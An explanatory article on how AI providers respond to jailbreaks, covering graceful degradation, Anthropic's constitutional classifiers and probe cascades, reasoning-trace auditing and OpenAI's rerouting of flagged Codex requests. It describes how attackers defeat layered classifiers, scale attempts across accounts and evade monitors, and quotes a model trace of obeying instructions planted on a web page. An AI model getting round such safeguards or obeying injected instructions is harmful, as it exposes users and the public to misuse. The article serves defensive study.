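# Graceful degradation and reasoning-trace auditing as responses to jailbreaks of deployed AI systems

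## Jailbreaks, failing safely and reasoning traces

Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train these models to refuse certain requests and add other safeguards. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks "is not currently possible for any model provider". Developers therefore also plan for attacks that partly or fully succeed. They can reduce what the system will do once they suspect an attack, which engineers call graceful degradation. They can also inspect the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working toward an answer, for signs of misuse.

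A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few forbidden tasks, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of them. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can work through every step of a harmful project without finding a new technique each time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its strongest models, Anthropic rates narrow jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity, even when they produce something harmful, because their narrowness limits what the attacker can do.

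The harm from a jailbreak depends on both its breadth and its uplift, which is the harmful capability a person gains from a system beyond what other available tools would give. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

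The usual attacker on a hosted system is a user who can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the model's internals or the developer's private instructions. This attacker learns about the defences only from the replies. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how much adaptation helps an attacker. They tested two small open models on 300 harmful tasks from a standard test set, using another language model as an attacker that rewrote its prompt after each failure, for up to ten attempts. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models, a single fixed prompt per task succeeded on 34.0% of tasks with no defence, while the ten-attempt attacker succeeded on 74.3%. With the strongest defence they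 tried, the rates were 9.7% and 45.0%.

Most of that rise came from persistence. When the researchers hid the replies and told the attacking model only that it had failed, it still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled tasks against the strongest defence. But a separate classifier, a smaller AI system that labels text as allowed or not, stopped each run at the first success. A real user has no such signal and has to work out from the reply whether the attack worked, which is easy when the system refuses outright and harder when it returns a plausible but weaker answer. Providers may therefore still gain from concealing how their safeguards respond.

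### Stopping, carrying on and doing less

Graceful degradation comes from fault-tolerant computing, a field named in the mid-1960s that studies machines that keep working when parts of them break. In 1988 the computer engineer Behrooz Parhami, in *From Defects to Failures*, set out six steps from a defective component to a failed system, with degraded service as the last step before failure. In his example, when a car's brake-fluid pipe leaks, the driver first notices that the pedal needs more force, and the brakes have failed only when the car does not slow in time.

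In *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, Shelton and Koopman (2002) proposed a measure of graceful degradation. They define a system as degrading gracefully if its usefulness falls gradually as individual parts fail. In their model of an elevator, losing the component that chooses the next floor makes the car stop at every floor, so passengers still arrive, but later. To score a system, they count the combinations of working and broken parts that leave it useful, take the base-2 logarithm and divide by the number of parts. The score is 0 for a system that any single breakage disables and 1 for a system that remains somewhat useful under any combination of breakages.

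The analogy with AI is imperfect because Shelton and Koopman assumed that a broken part stops producing output, which makes the failure easy to detect. They set aside parts that keep producing well-formed but wrong output. A jailbroken model behaves like those parts, giving fluent, complete answers even though nothing in it has broken. A detector therefore has to judge whether the request or the answer is suspect, and it will sometimes be wrong. The provider is also withdrawing a working capability from a person who may be trying to get it back. Security engineers have addressed a similar problem through intrusion tolerance, which accepts that some break-ins will succeed and tries to keep them from compromising the security of the whole system.

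If the classifier that screens requests to a chatbot crashes, the provider can fail closed (stop answering until the classifier works again), fail open (send requests to the model unscreened), or degrade gracefully (answer at reduced capability). The provider has the same options when the classifier works and flags a request as suspicious.

Failing open is listed as *CWE-636* in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses kept by MITRE, an American nonprofit. MITRE attributes the flaw to a wish to keep things running and support costs low. In its example, an attacker overfills a network switch's address table, and the switch then broadcasts everyone's traffic, so an eavesdropper receives it too. MITRE suggests limiting the table entries for any one connection so that the others can run normally, which is a form of graceful degradation.

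Government glossaries call the middle course "fail soft". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) entry *fail soft* defines it as "selective termination of affected, non-essential system functions". "Fail safe" is more ambiguous. NIST's *fail safe* covers shutdowns that prevent damage to life and property but may still leave a security hole, as when a fire alarm unlocks every door in a building.

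An AI provider that would rather do less than stop has several things it can turn down:

- The model that answers. In a fallback, the provider hands a flagged request to a less capable model, which answers in place of the stronger one, as OpenAI does with suspicious requests to its coding tool Codex.
- The detail of the answer. The same model can explain a subject in general terms and leave out the working steps.
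- Tool access. A model that can run code or browse the web for the user can lose those tools and go on giving advice.
- Speed. A cap on requests per hour works directly against an attacker who relies on retrying.
- The account's standing. The provider can ask for proof of identity, withdraw the strongest models from one customer, or suspend the account.

Falling back to a weaker model protects people only if that model cannot do the harmful task either, or does it no better than tools the attacker already has. Account standing matters most when the text of a request is not enough to judge whether it is legitimate. For example, breaking into a computer system is ordinary work for a hired security tester and a crime for anyone else. Anthropic distinguishes the two by who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

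### Reasoning traces and their readers

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes a model that restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that do not work. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces the reasoning T and the answer A. The user receives A, and the provider decides who can read T.

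Users usually do not see the raw reasoning trace. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, it hid the trace and showed a summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives user experience, competitive advantage and future monitoring as the reasons. On monitoring, OpenAI argued that a trace is informative only if the model can write anything in it. OpenAI therefore would not train the trace to comply with policy, and it did not want users to see the unfiltered result. Anthropic also never returns the raw trace. Developers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, an empty field.

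Commercial protection has since become a larger part of the case for hiding reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts them to hinder distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. The encrypted trace is sent back and forth with the conversation, and if the conversation around it has changed, the system fails closed by returning an error. Developers who want their applications to keep running can instead choose a small-scale form of graceful degradation, in which the trace is dropped and the model answers without it.

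Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that visible reasoning traces would let users notice and report problems. But they also fear that visibility would push developers to train traces to look safe, which could make the traces useless as evidence. They recommend neither showing traces to users nor hiding them.

Reasoning can serve as a safeguard at several points in a system, and descriptions of safeguards often fail to distinguish them. One is in the main model, which can reason about safety before it answers. OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to apply them in context. On a set of difficult harmful prompts that included jailbreaks, an early version of o1 responded safely 93.4% of the time, against 71.4% for GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training. Compliance with harmless borderline requests also rose slightly, from 91% to 93%.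 This safeguard works without anyone reading the trace. However, the model weighs the rules with the attacker's text in its context, so an argument that sways the answer may sway the reasoning too.

A safety reasoner is a separate model that reasons about whether a conversation breaks policy. It produces its own reasoning and doesn't need to see the main model's trace. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a related design that takes less compute, in which the model under attack re-read its draft answer in a fresh context containing only the draft and an instruction to look for harm, so the attacker's prompt could not influence the check directly. This check accounted for most of the advantage that their strongest defence had over defences that only rework the prompt.

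By contrast, an auditor reads the main model's trace. Korbak and colleagues describe an automated system that flags suspicious interactions so that the provider can block the response, replace it or examine it further. They give two reasons to expect this to work. A model has to use the trace as working memory on hard enough tasks, and it tends to write out its reasoning on easier ones anyway. Models that misbehave often write in the trace what they are doing. For example, the paper quotes the kind of trace left by a model that had obeyed instructions planted on a web page, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

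However, a trace with no sign of harm is only weak evidence that the model did nothing harmful. Some harmful tasks need no written reasoning, a model can do the incriminating reasoning in its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), and training can make traces look more harmless. Some auditors therefore use a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations instead of the text. Korbak and colleagues mainly worry about a model with bad intentions of its own, whereas in a jailbreak the bad intentions are usually the user's, and an auditor has to infer them from how the model has understood the request.

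### Missed attacks and false alarms

Whatever a detector reads, it can miss harmful cases or flag harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Bayoumi and colleagues first built their defence with a gate, a classifier that scored each prompt so that only risky ones would get the extra protection. The gate passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, a recall of 61%, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. They then removed the gate and protected every request. A system that degrades only on suspicion cannot do the same, because it would degrade service for everybody, so any attack its detector misses reaches a model with its full capabilities.

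Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how rare attacks are. If the same gate screens 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it catches 61 attacks and raises 999 false alarms. Precision is then below 6%, so refusing every flagged request would mostly turn away people who have done nothing wrong. This makes a reduced answer look more attractive than a refusal.

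Providers can miss fewer harmful requests by flagging more harmless ones. Anthropic does this deliberately, setting its classifiers to flag a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. When Bayoumi and colleagues applied their full defence to every request, wrongful refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on one model and from 8.0% to 25.6% on the other. The test used 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, so wrongful refusals would presumably be less common in ordinary traffic.

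Judging a particular design means asking what triggers the response, what the attacker still gets and what the legitimate user loses. The trigger may be a single request, a whole conversation, the reasoning trace or the history of an account. The attacker's gains include the weaker answer, the chance to try again and any hint that the attempt was detected. The legitimate user's loss depends on how far the answer falls short and whether the user is told that it does.

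## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers under sustained attack

A provider must detect an attack before it can cut back service to the attacker or act on what a reasoning trace reveals. The detectors with the best-documented public testing are the constitutional classifiers that Anthropic introduced in 2025 to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Fable 5 still relies on classifiers, which Anthropic combines with access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact.

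Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* to defend against universal jailbreaks. They reason that a person without scientific training needs detailed, correct help at nearly every step of making such a weapon, and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

### From written rules to a stopped answer

The developers start by writing a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow and block. The version for chemical weapons allows content explaining the properties of household chemicals but blocks content on purifying restricted ones. Listing allowed content helps the classifier distinguish ordinary chemistry from what it should block, and Sharma and colleagues found this essential for keeping wrongful refusals down.

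A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. The developers add harmless questions from contractors. Because the training data come from the written list, the developers can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating the data again, without waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

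They use these data to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the answer while Claude is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a threshold. Legitimate users can therefore watch an answer appear at the usual speed instead of waiting for a check at the end.

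To train the output classifier on an answer of T tokens, t₁ to t_T, Sharma and colleagues minimise

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k)), summed over k = 1 to T.

The label y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, penalises each running estimate p for its distance from the label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for poor next-token prediction, and the constant λ sets its weight. Because the deployed system cannot reverse a decision to stop, the developers replace the running estimate with the highest estimate so far as training goes on. One false alarm early in a harmless answer then raises the loss for the rest of that answer.

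An output classifier can stop an answer only after it has already revealed harmful information. Sharma and colleagues measured how often this happens using 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took the answers that the output classifier caught, cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it, and found harmful information in 117 of the fragments, or about 1.2% of the 10,000 answers.

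Cutting off an answer is a refusal, not graceful degradation. A legitimate user loses the rest of the answer, and an attacker learns roughly which words triggered the classifier.

### The bug bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic first tested a prototype of the classifiers through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 by finding one technique that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it got at least half the unguarded model's score. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could usually resubmit once.

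They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, though nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier triggered.

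The programmer Simon Willison objected to the contest's goal because a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The results partly support his objection, since only four reports succeeded on the hardest question while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. A person who needed only the easier answers therefore faced a much weaker defence. However, Sharma and colleagues judged many of the high-scoring answers less useful than their scores implied, because participants had found ways to satisfy the checklist without getting much dangerous detail.

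The prototype was also far too strict to deploy. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the bounty showed what classifiers could do when wrongful refusals hardly mattered. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed topics, and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, although people asking about chemistry saw a larger increase. Running the classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%.

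In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by its classifiers, answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. For the first five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four participants succeeded in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a technique that Anthropic considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

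Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that each winner needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even participants who had already succeeded on seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so a technique that worked widely still had to be adapted to each new question. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers that passed scored only about 70% as high as answers from an unguarded model, partly because participants moved on as soon as they passed.

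Participants in the demonstration had an easier task than real attackers. They got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, which real attackers lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who repeatedly triggered them.

### A cheap probe and a costlier check

These figures describe an earlier version of the system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned in *Constitutional Classifiers++* after further testing exposed a weakness. The output classifier read each answer without the prompt, and some harmful answers look innocent on their own. The researchers replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It reduced the rate of serious jailbreaks by about half but cost 50% more to run.

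Anthropic's researchers then used a cascade to save much more computation than they had added. A lightweight detector screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more computation. The system refuses only after this second check, so the first detector can raise many false alarms. Each one uses some computing time but doesn't deny a user an answer.

In the final version the cheap detector is a probe. As Claude writes a token, its layers produce a long list of activations, which the probe turns into a probability of harm:

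p = σ(Wᵀψ + b).

Here ψ is the list of activations, W holds one learned weight for each, b is a constant and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small classifier. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger it.

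When the probe's averaged score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, also scores the exchange. The system then adds the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. The combination works better than either detector alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

If the probe misses an attack, the attack never reaches the classifier. This flaw led Bayoumi and colleagues to drop their gate. A cascade therefore needs a probe that errs heavily toward escalating. Cunningham and colleagues tested their cascade on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges passed the further check.

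To compare the designs, the researchers paid outsiders to attack each with eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if more than five of the resulting answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
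| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The extra computing the classifiers need has clearly fallen by a large amount. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that figure compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the original design in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

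The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours and did not get answers to all eight questions. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but about 12% of the time they would have produced one or none by chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions partway through the series, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

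A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that determined experts find. No participant produced a universal jailbreak against the cascade of two classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues report that expert attackers outside the programme did so with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How repeated attempts add up

A low success rate per attempt does not protect a system that allows unlimited attempts. Suppose each attempt gets past the classifiers with probability q, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

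1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of n independent attempts has probability q of passing the classifier, the chance that at least one passes is about 63% when q = 1% and n = 100. Halving either q or n lowers it to 39%. For small q, the chance is close to 1 − e^(−nq), which depends only on the product of n and q. A provider that stops an attacker after a tenth as many attempts therefore gains about as much as one that makes its classifier ten times harder to pass. Suspending the account after 20 attempts would lower the chance to 18% at q = 1%.

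The bounty on the final cascade yielded one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, which makes q about 0.0005%. At that rate, an attacker with 200 attempts would have about a 0.1% chance of success, but one with a thousand accounts and 200 attempts on each would have about a 64% chance. A limit on attempts therefore works only if it applies to each person and not just to each account, which makes identity checks and the detection of linked accounts part of the defence.

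Real attempts are not independent, and assuming that they are can make estimates too high or too low. Attackers learn from failure, so q tends to rise. In the public demonstration, five days passed without a complete success, and then there were four in the next two days. Once a universal jailbreak works, q is close to 1 for everyone who obtains a copy.

Other dependencies help the defender. Sending the same prompt again mostly produces the same result, so a hundred near-copies amount to far fewer than a hundred independent attempts. Questions also differ in difficulty. If half of them have a q of 2% and the other half cannot be jailbroken, the average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a randomly chosen question succeeds is only 43%.

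Partial protection also compounds when a harmful project needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process whose steps must all succeed, assuming that a person completes each step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their most successful bounty participant got full detail on six questions out of ten, so they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting full detail and a 40% chance of getting half. The success rate per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% with an unguarded model to about two in a million with a guarded one.

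The assumption of independence matters even more in that calculation than in the formula for repeated attempts. A person can retry a failed step, and a universal jailbreak that returns full detail removes the protection from all 50 steps at once. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration.

### Making attacks slow, costly and noticeable

Researchers, including McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues in *STACK*, have defeated layered classifier pipelines by attacking the layers in turn, so adding layers does not solve the problem. Anthropic says it never expected its classifiers to stop every attacker. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4, describes a plan to make universal jailbreaks harder to find, detect those that are found, and use what it learns to improve the classifiers.

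Anthropic's plan assumes that a person building such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. An attack that takes 50 hours to develop and stops working a few days later would not sustain a project of that length. The attacker would also leave a record of blocked requests, and the company has proposed investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. More powerful classifiers that are too slow to run during a conversation can search stored traffic for attacks that got through.

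Anthropic kept a bounty running on the deployed system in 2025 to learn about jailbreaks early. The top reward was $26,000, which Anthropic calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. It also hired firms to monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks being offered.

Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations on it and retrain the classifier to block them. It tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier bounty, training on variations of the first half and measuring on the later half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. Retraining also raised the share of advanced biology questions wrongly flagged in a test set from 17.9% to 21.5%.

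This test probably overstates how well the method works, because the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier and had no chance to adapt to the new one. In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. It also acknowledged weaker protection against threats for which a little guidance is enough, since an attacker who needs only a few answers can finish before anyone responds.

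Evading the classifiers can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two jailbreaks, and its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that a more careful attacker could preserve more of the model's ability, so the provider cannot count on this loss.

Outside testers have found that jailbreaks are becoming harder to find, though unevenly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from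 minutes to several hours.

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by running an automated toolkit of known techniques against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and on some models an expert could find about ten times as many jailbreaks. An attacker who gives up on a well-defended model can also switch to one that is cheaper to jailbreak, which limits how much any single company's classifiers can reduce the overall danger.

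## OpenAI's rerouting of suspicious Codex requests to a weaker model

OpenAI used a form of graceful degradation for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released on February 5, 2026. The model powers Codex, an agent that writes code, edits files and runs commands for programmers. When OpenAI's monitors detected signs of a cyberattack, they could reroute the request to an older model, GPT-5.2, instead of refusing it as Anthropic's classifiers do.

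According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. A High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, but it applied the safeguards for High models as a precaution because the model had passed the threshold on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In one test, which involved breaking into simulated networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

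Refusing every suspicious request would have hurt the people OpenAI most wanted to help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may intend either to fix the flaws or to exploit them.

### How a request reached the weaker model

OpenAI sorted cybersecurity requests into three levels of risk. Low-risk dual use is educational or ordinary security work that someone could misuse. High-risk dual use includes complex exploitation techniques, large-scale scanning and automated searches for flaws, as long as nobody steals data or does damage. The third level, harmful actions, includes stealing credentials and running malware on other people's systems.

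OpenAI first trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk work and to refuse harmful actions. For high-risk dual-use requests, it trained the model to give a safe completion, which is the most helpful answer that leaves out the risky information.

Two other models monitored the conversation. A fast topical classifier checked whether the content concerned cybersecurity. If so, it passed the content to a safety reasoner, which assigned it to one of the three levels. OpenAI describes the monitor as reading prompts, tool calls (the agent's instructions to other software) and outputs. It does not list the model's reasoning trace, so this was not reasoning-trace auditing. Reading the tool calls partly makes up for that, because an agent has to issue commands to attack a network.

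When the safety reasoner raised a flag, OpenAI rerouted some high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2 and could also record a strike against the account. OpenAI put accounts with worrying records through automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, human review. It could then warn the user, withdraw the most advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for Codex users, offered affected accounts a way to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals joined by verifying their identity, and businesses could request access for a whole team. Members still could not use the model to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission, and OpenAI kept monitoring them. A member who frequently sought help with harmful actions could lose access again.

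OpenAI also limited access to the model at first. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users got it immediately, but OpenAI withheld full access through its programming interface (API), which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

The evidence on how much weaker GPT-5.2 was at cyberattacks is mixed. OpenAI ran 11 of its simulated break-ins on both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-thinking, a version of the fallback model. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 10 of them, and GPT-5.2-thinking in 7. In tests by the security company Irregular, however, GPT-5.2-thinking had the higher average success rate on simulated network attacks (100% against 86%) and on finding and exploiting flaws (80% against 72%), and the two models tied at 53% on evading detection.

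Irregular ran the two models in different software, so its comparison is rough. GPT-5.2-thinking also follows OpenAI's cybersecurity policy slightly more closely and would refuse an attacker somewhat more often. Even so, rerouting probably left a capable attacker with a good deal of help. The attacker mostly lost GPT-5.3-Codex's greater persistence through long, unstable operations.

### What the monitors missed

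OpenAI set the topical classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the safety reasoner on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Security experts labelled each example by hand. On user prompts, the reasoner had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1%. On the model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three of every four responses it flagged were false positives.

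A harmful prompt needs to evade only one of the two monitors. If the topical classifier missed a tenth of the difficult prompts at random, the two together would catch 0.9 × 77.8%, or about 70%. The true figure may well be higher, since an openly offensive request is easy to recognise as about cybersecurity, and the monitor can still catch a missed prompt when the model responds.

OpenAI then had red-teamers, testers who act as attackers, try to defeat the safety reasoner. In the first campaign, they looked for a universal jailbreak that would produce forbidden content on all six example prompts. They spent 1,375 hours and made 21 submissions, of which 6 were complete universal jailbreaks and 14 were partial, working on at least four of the prompts. That averages about 229 hours per complete jailbreak, but the more skilled groups succeeded sooner and some less skilled groups never did.

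Participants in Anthropic's first bug bounty had found no complete jailbreak in more than three times as many hours, but they were testing a prototype too strict to deploy, so the comparison is biased in Anthropic's favor.

In a second campaign, red-teamers spent 2,151 hours looking for forbidden content that the safety reasoner failed to flag. They filed 279 reports, and expert labellers confirmed 132 of them.

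The red-teamers started with GPT-5.2-thinking in December 2025 and finished with GPT-5.2-Codex in January 2026, while OpenAI adjusted the reasoner and the policy behind it. They did not test the newer model that OpenAI released, though OpenAI thought it would probably not change the results much. A larger gap is that the reasoner blocked whatever it flagged during these tests. The tests therefore measured how well OpenAI could detect an attack, but not how far an attacker would get with answers from GPT-5.2.

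AISI also tested a model with the safety reasoner switched on. In about 10 hours of manual work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak that scored 0.778 on a set of forbidden requests supplied by OpenAI. The score is pass@200, meaning a request counts as answered if any of 200 attempts succeeds. If all the requests were equally hard and the attempts independent, a success rate of 0.75% per attempt would produce that score, and an attacker limited to ten attempts would succeed on about 7% of requests.

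OpenAI launched the model anyway. It judged that, given the other safeguards, the jailbreaks were not serious enough to block the release, and it promised to fix them. More broadly, it argued that new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, that people who found one would still face detection and enforcement, and that a bug bounty and rapid repairs would deal with jailbreaks that became public. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected that causing severe harm would take a long campaign, which gives a provider time to notice.

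Later detection is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because Codex analyzes a session more deeply only when the safety reasoner flags it. A jailbreak that reliably evades the reasoner therefore also avoids the deeper analysis. Account-level enforcement works best against an attacker who fails many times before succeeding, as someone using AISI's jailbreak would have done. OpenAI also acknowledged that an attacker might pass the identity check, return under a new name after a ban, or assemble useful help from requests that each look low-risk.

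### Why most flagged users can be innocent

The safety reasoner's precision came from a test set full of difficult cases. In live traffic harmful requests are much rarer, which lowers precision, although most harmless requests are also easier to recognise, which raises it. Precision can be written as

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that the system flags.

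Suppose Codex receives a million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. With 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the system catches 800 harmful requests and flags 9,990 harmless ones. Precision is about 7%, so about 13 of every 14 flagged requests are harmless. These inputs are invented, but they are not pessimistic about the system's accuracy.

Even if the system caught all 1,000 harmful requests, precision would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 44%. Low precision also makes attackers harder to find, because reviewers have to pick them out from thousands of innocent users. OpenAI lists this "needle-in-a-haystack" problem among the risks that remained at launch.

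Acting on accounts instead of single requests could reduce the harm from mistaken flags, since one flag need not trigger a restriction. Suppose OpenAI restricted an account after three flags in 20 requests. If every harmless request had the same independent 1% chance of being flagged, only about 1 in 1,000 harmless accounts would reach that threshold.

But false alarms are not random. Suppose they all fall on the 5% of users whose work resembles hacking. The average false-alarm rate is still 1%, but for these users it is 20%, and about 79% of them would reach three flags within 20 requests. Requiring several flags reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't protect users whose normal work repeatedly triggers false alarms. This is presumably why OpenAI needed a separate route for people who do security work all day.

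### The wrongly flagged users of February 2026

Within days of the launch, programmers began reporting that GPT-5.2 was answering their requests without warning. One paying customer wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different one afternoon. The customer turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 listed as the model responding. According to a later note in the post, the problem came back after the customer had verified their identity.

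In a Hacker News discussion started by usefulposter, one user said that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake, and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. The commenter did not say how many people the bug affected.

Fixing a bug can stop the false flags it causes, but a low base rate produces them even when the monitor works as designed, as with the 9,990 harmless requests flagged in the example above. The two problems are hard to tell apart from the outside. OpenAI said it expected rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which could be true even if nearly everyone affected was innocent. The monitor in the example flags only about 1.1% of requests.

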